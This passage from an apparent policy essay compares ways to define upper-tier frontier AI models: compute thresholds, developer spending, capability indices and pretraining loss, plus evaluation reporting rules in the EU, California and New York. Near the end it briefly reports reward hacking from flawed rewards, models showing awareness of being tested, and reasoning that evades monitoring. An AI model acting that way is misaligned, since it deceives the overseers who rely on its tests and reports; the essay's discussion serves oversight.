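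Lawmakers couldn't fix this simply by adding the two kinds of compute together. Take the dense model with 400 billion parameters again, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 × 10^11 FLOP. Suppose that a user has it reason for 50,000 tokens about a hard problem and repeats the attempt 1,000 times to pick the best answer:

(8 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^4) × 1,000 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP.

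That is about a millionth of the training compute. The extra compute might let the model solve a problem it would fail on a first attempt, but it would not visibly change a total reported to two significant digits.

Adding all users' inference to the training compute can make the total depend mostly on how popular the model is. If ten million people each had the model produce 10,000 tokens a day, its inference compute would overtake its training compute in about 15 months. A company can't know the combined total before release, and may never know it if people can download the model.

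A training threshold also rests on the assumption that the developer decides how capable the model will be, but much of that depends on how much inference compute is used by whoever runs the model. A hospital might give it a few seconds per question, while a criminal group might give it a week and run a thousand copies in parallel. The model's training compute is the same in both cases.

Stages after pretraining can change which model ranks higher, as OpenAI's models show. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3, meaning it was better at predicting text. But o3 was trained to reason at length before it answers, and it scored 149 on Anthropic's index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, 机器之心 reports. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of that difference. A complete compute count would include this training but not the longer reasoning it taught o3 to do, which takes place at inference.

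### Would a 10^25 threshold solve the problem?

Anthropic's proposal is the simplest remedy. Large developers in the United States would face the threshold that the EU already uses, and they would need only one compute count for both jurisdictions. California's law doesn't currently cover the hypothetical company with $600 million in revenue and a model at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but under the proposal it would be in the upper tier in both the United States and the EU.

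Lowering the threshold tenfold, from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, would only about double the number of models above it by the end of 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast. Limiting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, would reduce the added burden, because most of the additional models that matter to a regulator would come from companies that already have compliance staff.

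A lower threshold would probably help only briefly, however. At sixfold a year, the difference between 10^26 and 10^25 disappears in about 15 months. A legislature that took a year to pass the amendment would soon need another one. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 and below would eventually cover non-profit research projects such as Olmo 3, unless the law exempted them by some other test. A lower threshold makes sense as a repair to the present American laws, but lawmakers would still have to decide how to replace it.

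### Should the threshold rise with the largest models?

Raising the threshold, as Erben and colleagues recommend for the EU, addresses the opposite problem of covering too many models. Kumar and Manning examined a rule that would cover every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. Under their median forecast, this rule would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, while a fixed threshold would cover a growing number each year.

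A regulator with a small staff could handle 15 models a year. But if GPT-6 Astra is the largest run, the rule would set the threshold at 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP today, almost the same as California's, and would miss many of the same Claude models. With the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year, the threshold would rise to about 4.3 × 10^26 in 2027 and 2 × 10^27 in 2028. If a developer improved its methods instead of using more compute, its models would fall further below the threshold each year.

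Assigning any developer to a tier would also require knowing how much compute the largest training run used, a figure that developers keep secret. OpenAI could move a rival out of the upper tier by training a model with more compute.

The choice between raising and lowering the threshold reflects a disagreement about its purpose. A threshold meant to find the companies furthest ahead should rise with the compute used in the largest training run, while one meant to find every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as training becomes more efficient. At the growth rates used here, two such thresholds that started equal would differ by a factor of more than 700 after two years. The EU defines its upper tier by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. California's concern with weapons and cyberattacks favours lowering it, since a model that could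 help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous after a rival releases a better one.

### Could an agency keep the number up to date?

An agency can act faster than a legislature, and Heim and Koessler assumed that regulators would revise the compute threshold and add other measures over time. The European Commission can already revise the 10^25 threshold.

California's lawmakers twice considered how to update a compute threshold. The vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Government Operations Agency set the compute thresholds from 2027 (ETO AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). If the agency had not acted in time, the original definition would have stayed in force. The bill also kept separate cost tests of $100 million for training a model and $10 million for fine-tuning one, which would have risen only with inflation. At Olmo 3's prices, $100 million buys about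 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the agency could not have covered models that cost much less than that to train, however far it lowered the compute threshold.

Early drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general rewrite the definitions. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. The California State Assembly analysis records that the revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million before the bill passed. Legislators evidently wanted to keep control of who was covered, and each of these changes narrowed the law or made it harder to widen.

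There are decent reasons for that caution. Developers plan training runs months ahead and want to know which duties will apply when the run ends. If officials can change the threshold, companies can lobby them to change it, with less public attention than a vote would receive. Officials may also fail to use this power. The European Commission, for example, still hasn't moved its threshold, despite pressure from France and Germany.

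If efficiency improves sixfold a year and an agency reviews the threshold annually, the threshold will be off by nearly a factor of six just before each review. More frequent reviews would help, but the agency would need recent compute figures and test results to know where to set the threshold.

California may extend some safety duties to companies below the compute threshold. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, and for mandatory independent testing. If the legislature adopted them, mistakes in placing the threshold would matter less, although small developers would face requirements they are now exempt from.

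### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules for frontier AI should apply to the large companies that develop it rather than to individual models. A company would enter the upper tier based on its own characteristics, such as its annual spending on AI research and development.

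Their case rests partly on the weakness of model thresholds. By 2025, reasoning models had shown that training compute captures only part of what a system can do. But they also think many of the risks come from how the company operates. Its security determines whether someone can steal a model or the research behind it. Its managers decide how to use unreleased models internally and how quickly to deploy them. Regulators can easily miss such decisions if the law has them examine one model at a time, whereas banking regulators routinely examine how a whole institution manages risk.

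Anthropic's disclosure strengthens this argument more than it strengthens the case for 10^25. Kaplan says compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research even though single training runs can be modest, because developers also use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total spending includes all these uses. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone. The company would be in the upper tier under almost any spending threshold, without anyone having to decide whether to count a teacher model or a discarded run.

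The strongest evidence against tests of size comes from the history of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Bommasani pointed out had few employees when their models were already influential. Spending is a better measure than headcount, but it has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, so a threshold of $1 billion a year would probably have excluded it when it already had one of the leading models. A law could set a lower threshold, but it would then cover more companies that pose little risk.

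Defining the spending would also take care. Large technology firms use machine learning to rank advertisements and recommend videos. A company could also try to move research into an affiliate or describe it as product development. Accountants deal with similar questions when companies claim tax credits for research. The law would also need to exclude a bank or carmaker that spends heavily on adapting other companies' models, perhaps by covering only developers that have trained their own foundation model above some low compute threshold.

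Revenue is easier to audit, but California and New York apply their revenue test on top of the compute test, so it can only remove companies from the upper tier. A rich developer whose efficient models stay below 10^26 remains outside that tier, and the revenue test excludes well-funded start-ups that a test of research spending would include.

Three imaginary developers show how the remedies differ. An established laboratory has trained a leading model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $5 billion a year and spends $4 billion on AI research. A start-up with no revenue has used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spends $1.5 billion. A small company has found an unusually efficient method and used only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It earns $20 million and spends $50 million.

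| Test for the upper tier | Established laboratory | Start-up | Small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | No | No | No |
| Over 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Yes | No | No |
| Over 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No |
| Within a factor of ten of GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute | No | Yes | No |
| Over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Yes | Yes | No |

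The EU's plain threshold of 10^25 FLOP works as well here as the spending test. After two years of sixfold efficiency gains, however, the laboratory could train an equally capable model with about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If it trained nothing larger, it would fall below the EU threshold while still spending billions on research, but a spending test would keep it in the upper tier.

Lawmakers could also use both tests and place a developer in the upper tier if it met either one. Casper and colleagues suggested something similar for compute and cost. The spending test would cover the leading companies whatever methods they used, and the compute test would cover an outsider that put most of its money into one very large training run. Lawmakers could then let the compute threshold rise and still cover the established developers.

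None of these tests would cover the small company. If its model had a dangerous ability, the European Commission could still place the model in the upper tier by its own decision, but someone would first have to notice the ability.

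## What must developers report about performance?

Detecting a model's dangerous abilities requires test results, whether the developer is a start-up or one of the largest companies. Developers usually publish some results when they release a model, in a document called a model card, system card or model report. This document typically gives scores for skills such as mathematics and programming, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and the developer's reasons for thinking the model is safe enough to release.

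A correct score can still mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3 had scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. The older o1 had the same score, so o3 seemed no better at virology. But OpenAI had used an easy format, in which each question has one correct answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must pick every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) suggest in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format.

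### What does a reader need to interpret a score?

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report scores one, half or zero points on each of 28 criteria, which cover all of the six items below except contamination.

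| Item | What the report should state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which version the developer tested, and with which safeguards | An early version may be weaker than the released one, and a model that refuses to answer may look less capable than it is |
| Prompts and tools | The instructions, software and computing time the model had | Better prompting or extra tools can raise a score as much as a much larger model would |
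| Number of attempts | How many times the model tried, and whether the score is an average or the best result | A model may fail on average but succeed now and then |
| Test contamination | Whether the training data included the questions | The model may have memorised the answers |
| Human comparison | How people scored, how many took part and what qualifications they had | An "expert" could be a graduate student or a specialist with decades of experience |
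| Uncertainty | A margin of error | A small gap between two models may be chance |

Failing to report contamination probably does less harm for a test of dangerous capabilities than for a mathematics test. A model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is, which leads to too much caution rather than too little.

McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to state which scores would change their minds. A developer might decide in advance that a model scoring below 60 per cent, the level of science undergraduates, lacks expert laboratory skills. If it chose the number after seeing the results, it could pick one the model happened to satisfy. They also ask for a sample question and answer, which can convey the difficulty of a test better than a description.

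All of this has to appear in one document, even if the creators of a test have already published the human scores elsewhere. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test if readers could see what was wrong with it.

Older formats are less suitable. The original model-card template, from 2019, covered ethical considerations but had no dedicated structure for safety evaluations, according to *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a newer format. FactSheets, another older format, describes a whole AI service, which may combine several models, so readers may be unable to tell whether a good result came from the model or from another part of the service.

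### One exam, three very different scores

Even with all this information, a score depends on what counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four slightly different versions.

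Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers calculated the chance of getting a question right on a single try, which is the score developers usually publish. They also calculated two measures for four tries at each of the four questions in a family. The easier one is the chance of getting at least one of those 16 answers right, and the stricter one is the chance of getting all 16 right.

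| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on a single try but averaged 86 per cent on the strictest measure. The gaps between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but more than 29 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

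Suppose a model gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right, which is 96 per cent. For the question with the one wrong answer, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers, and only five of them avoid the mistake. The model therefore has a one-in-three chance of four correct answers on that question. It is certain to get the other three questions right, so its score for the family is

1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15 ≈ 33 per cent.

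The best measure to report depends on what the reader is worried about. A company that wants a model to process thousands of invoices unattended should look at the last column. The middle column is more relevant for a test of weapons knowledge, because a criminal can ask many times and may need only one good answer, as long as they can recognise it. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the highest score to be the most informative in most tests of dangerous abilities.

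Scores also depend on the model's settings and the scoring rules. On the strictest measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3 per cent at its low reasoning setting and 67.6 per cent at its highest. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by 4.4 percentage points. A developer could publish quite different but accurate numbers by choosing different settings and scoring rules.

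The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The human comparison is also limited, because people answered one question from each family, once each, and nobody measured how often a person would give 16 correct answers in a row. People got 90.8 per cent right, which is below the top models' score on a single try. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind and a Google model graded the answers, though two OpenAI models scored highest.

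### The EU sends most of the detail to the regulator

In the EU, developers of upper-tier models must describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail in the technical documentation, according to the copy of Annex XI in *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission explains that authorities receive this documentation on request and that the public has no right to see it.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives much more detail. Providers can sign this voluntary code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves the documentation of upper-tier evaluations to the safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). That chapter requires signatories to prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office before they put an upper-tier model on the market.

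The Model Report must include all evaluation results that matter for understanding the model's systemic risks. The provider must explain what the tasks were, how it scored them and how it drew out the model's abilities. Where applicable, it must compare the scores with human results, and it must also compare them across model versions and test settings. These requirements overlap substantially with STREAM.

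The provider must also attach at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a larger sample if the AI Office asks. Random selection prevents the provider from showing only answers that support its conclusions. An official reading the answers could notice, for instance, that the model had produced a dangerous answer but lost marks for using the wrong units.

Much of the Model Report sets out the provider's reasoning. The provider must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin it allowed, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It must explain how it decided to go ahead and say whether outsiders influenced the decision. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how the abilities of future versions may differ. Smaller companies are allowed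 to give less detail.

The public sees much less. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, the Code's commitments include publishing a summarised version of the Model Report "as necessary". That wording allows a short public account, or possibly none.

### California and New York rely on public summaries

By contrast, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish risk summaries, but it doesn't define a summary. It doesn't require the number of attempts, a comparison with human performance or a margin of error, so a developer could arguably comply with a few paragraphs. It also doesn't require scores for ordinary skills or reliability, and frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't have to publish any test results.

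The published safety framework supplies some of the missing context. It must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it uses outside testers, and how it reviews the assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. But the release report covers only assessments the developer carried out under its own framework, so each company largely decides what to test and report. Because the law also requires companies to follow their frameworks, a company that promises a specific test takes on more legal risk than one that promises "appropriate testing".

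An ordinary model card is enough if it contains the required information. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. They can redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

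California's Office of Emergency Services routinely receives confidential test summaries only about the internal use of frontier models, and these are exempt from the state's public records law. For a released model, officials normally see the same summary as the public.

The New York State Assembly copied California's rules on summaries, false statements and blacked-out text. A New York developer needs the new office's agreement on its schedule for confidential reports on internal use, whereas a California developer can set its own. From 2028 the office will produce an annual report with any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, leaving out trade secrets and other sensitive material. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

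| Rule | Performance information for the public | Performance information for the regulator only |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, upper tier | None required | Evaluation strategies and results, on request |
| EU Code of Practice, signatories with upper-tier models | Summary of the Model Report, as necessary | Full Model Report with sample answers |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | Framework and summaries of risk assessments and results | Summaries of risks from internal use |
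| New York RAISE Act, large frontier developers | More detailed framework and the same summaries | Summaries of risks from internal use |

### How good are the reports that developers publish?

Reed and colleagues graded the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. All three reports date from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed available. For most of the tests, two people graded the reporting separately and then settled their differences with the third author. The team also sent its findings to the companies for comment.

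For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report gave at least part of the required information about at least one test. Only eight criteria were fully met in any report. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and eight of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met five of 19. No report included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of the evidence that would have changed the conclusion.

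Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores that other researchers had already published. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison somewhat overstates the model's performance relative to the experts, because they took the harder version of that test.

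Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required recalling facts or planning a series of steps.

These results come from only three reports, which are now about a year and a half old. All three graders had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own idea of good reporting. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

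Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, looked at more models in less depth. In 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and documents for five leading models, they found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 labels. A reader who wants to compare two models may therefore struggle to find the relevant passages. California and New York don't prescribe a template for risk results, although the EU prescribes one for the training-content summary.

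Mamirov and colleagues then scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Their method gives 45 per cent of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, while most providers scored below 60. The models lost the most points for missing information on deceptive behaviour, invented facts and child safety.

xAI's high score is surprising, because it received only 14 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much more than safety. A company may document its safety tests fairly well and still reveal little about how it built the model, though such an inexpensive scoring method may also have been too generous.

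### Should dangerous results stay secret?

A public report could help people who want to misuse a model. A description of how testers got past the safeguards, or a detailed question about modifying a virus, might serve as instructions. Even a score alone could draw attention to the model that gives the best help with biological weapons.

McCaslin and colleagues would let developers leave out such details without losing points if they showed them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and included a statement from it in the report. A developer could publish a sample question without the pathogen's name or the steps in the answer and still show how much expertise the task requires.

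This solution works well for hazardous methods, but much of what Reed and colleagues found missing, such as human scores, margins of error and the number of attempts, wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. OpenAI's report gave the answer format of its virology test, and that harmless detail was enough for outsiders to work out why SecureBio had found an improvement and OpenAI hadn't.

Hiding part of a report doesn't help when the conclusion alone would attract people with bad intentions. But once a model is released, anyone with access can test it, so keeping its score secret probably gains little. Secrecy is easier to defend for a model that only the developer can use, since reporting its abilities might encourage someone to steal it.

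Secrecy also means fewer people can find mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues warn that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science, and developers often run these tests under great time pressure. A small public office may not employ a virologist who would notice a poor test question. McCaslin and colleagues point to Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients faced a higher risk of heart problems. Confidential filing wouldn't catch every fraud either. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, so sending more of the results to a regulator wouldn't have exposed the fraud.

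It can also be hard to tell a dangerous detail from a commercially valuable one. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold their testing methods for either reason. SB 53 lets developers redact text on either ground. They must give their reason, but no official routinely sees what they removed.

Supporters of confidential reporting argue that hazardous details can go to the regulator alone. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories report their full results and sample answers to the AI Office. SB 53 instead lets developers keep the details to themselves. California could require them to file the full version with the state, since they already have to keep it for five years.

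## Could measured performance set the tier?

The EU AI Act's upper tier is meant for models that match or exceed the performance of the most advanced ones, and compute serves as a proxy for that performance. To test performance directly, the European Commission would need a scale for comparing any two models, and results early enough to affect how a developer handles a new one. Benchmark scores arrive later than compute figures, and no single benchmark covers everything a general-purpose model can do.

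Benchmark results already count when a provider contests its tier or the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII. Because the Commission can add benchmarks, it could routinely use capability scores to place models in the upper tier without rewriting the Act.

Developers may be able to predict some scores in advance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple formula predicts accuracy on several popular benchmarks from the training budget when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. But a forecast based on the budget won't account for a better training method or the gains from post-training, and a compute threshold has the same main weaknesses.

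### Putting every model on one scale

The most developed candidate is an index that combines many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, who used one to estimate how quickly algorithms improve, assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α controls how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. When C equals D, the model scores 50 per cent.

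Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and that of o3 at 2.51. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 5, the formula predicts scores of σ(−1.05), or about 26 per cent, for GPT-4.5 and σ(1.05), or about 74 per cent, for o3. On a much easier benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and the same slope, both would score above 99 per cent, so the test would hardly separate them.

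The formula also works in reverse. Suppose model A scores 60 per cent on the benchmark above. Its capability is then

2.3 + ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ 5 ≈ 2.38.

Model B never took that test, but it scored 30 per cent on a harder one with a difficulty of 2.6 and a slope of 4. Its capability is

2.6 + ln(0.3 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 4 ≈ 2.39.

The two models are about equally capable, although B's score is half of A's.

Nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out any model with results on fewer than four of them. They set the zero point at the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande. That choice is arbitrary, so a capability of 2.5 means nothing by itself. Epoch AI's public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescales the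 numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

### How sharp a line could an index draw?

Index scores are estimates, and many models have similar scores. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers models up to December 2025, o3 scores 146.8, with a confidence interval from 143.9 to 148.9. A legal threshold of 145 would have fallen within the confidence intervals of 15 models, including o3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A developer could reasonably dispute any of those classifications. Compute estimates have errors too, but a 30 per cent error matters less when the models being sorted differ a hundredfold in compute.

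The score also depends on who calculates it. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, while Anthropic's version of the index gives it 169.9, according to 机器之心. Anthropic's version includes some internal benchmarks, as the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, so outsiders can't fully reproduce it. The public version also depends on how perfect scores are treated, as Tim H (2026) describes in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, and perfect scores become more common as models improve on old benchmarks.

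A single number also hides specialisation, and Ho and colleagues admit that it can't really capture a model's abilities. Claude models did better than their index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A tier set by overall score could therefore miss a model that is ordinary overall but exceptional at one skill, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

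*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that AI capability has no true interval scale, on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. This matters little for a fixed threshold, since a regulator only has to know whether a model is above or below it. It matters more for the EU's relative test, because a rule that covered, for example, every model within ten points of the leader would assume that ten points means the same difference in capability every year.

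Such a rule would also need to specify whether an unreleased model can count as the leader. Anthropic's strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4 on the company's index, but an unreleased model from November 2026 scores 186.3. If only released models count, a ten-point rule sets the threshold at 169.4, which Claude Fable 5 barely meets. Counting the unreleased model would raise the threshold to 176.3. That would exclude Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, which scores 174.6, but still include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by a tenth of a point.

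### What do loss and perplexity measure?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler measure. Pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text, needs no collection of benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss would be

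(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and here it is about 2.15. The model's predictions are roughly as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens each time. Loss and perplexity always rise and fall together, so a rule could use either.

OpenAI measured 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. The company's staff consider this a good test because the code isn't public and the models haven't trained on it, according to notes titled *GPT 4.5*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761. The typical probability given to the correct next token so rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

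Most of that change is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The blog's author doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

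### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) holds that a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict text well, and that other methods mostly harness that intelligence. He wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. In Kaplan's summary, each laboratory would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

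The measure is attractive because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and is available to developers before reinforcement learning begins. It might also help predict abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 in November. At this year's pace, the company would reach 0.70 in early 2027.

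Pachocki proposed a limit on development rather than a legal tier. A regulator could still use loss to decide which models need closer attention. It could accept a cruder measure for that purpose, because a misclassified developer would face extra duties rather than a halt to its work.

However, the figures aren't yet comparable between companies. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, but these figures don't show that Claude 1 is better than GPT-6.2 Astra. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. The loss also depends on how software splits text into tokens. If the text in the example above came out as four tokens instead of three, and the model found the whole passage equally likely, the loss would fall from 0.77 to 0.58.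 OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether its curve corrects for this.

A regulator could fix much of this by testing every developer's models on the same hidden text and measuring the loss per character. It would have to keep the text out of all future training data and choose material that didn't favour one company, so it couldn't use OpenAI's codebase.

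### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published his own company's curve in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he thinks it tracks capability much better than total compute does. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most damaging is that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports these figures from his article:

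| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o1 or o3, which were more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Epoch AI's index rose by 26 points between those two models.

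The mismatch can also go the other way. According to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis, the fall in loss has sped up more in 2026 than the rise in the index. A regulator therefore can't infer a given gain in ability from a given fall in loss.

Kaplan also thinks loss would be too easy to manipulate once it had regulatory consequences. Developers could train and test a model in ways that make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. To look weaker on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, which an auditor would be more likely to catch.

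That argument holds for abilities that customers want. It is much weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, such as planning a biological attack, because a company loses few customers if its model scores badly on them. Heim and Koessler probably had such tests in mind when they rated capability evaluations as easier to game than compute.

The remaining drawback is that developers under a limit might take smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning to them. They could also spend the delay finding better training methods, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Kaplan considers heavy reinforcement learning the riskier approach. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave in other ways.

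Kaplan's evidence comes from automated audits of four Claude models that were post-trained at about the same time. The score for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. Kaplan accepts that this is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be being tested. The audits also covered only four models from one company, which is too few to settle the question.

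OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a model with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes the risk but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. This dispute matters less for a tier than for a limit, because a duty to file reports gives a developer a much weaker reason to stay below a threshold than a ban on crossing it would.

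### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model, including a combined index, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. The research measures describe the company more than the model, unlike an index, so they would suit rules that apply to developers.

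Anthropic has begun to publish some of this. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three measures: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. These could help a regulator see, before a new model came out, whether development was speeding up. But companies organise research differently, and there is no obvious unit for a "share" of research when a person and an AI agent work on the same experiment. These figures are probably better suited to reporting than to a legal threshold.

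### What happens when the tests run out?

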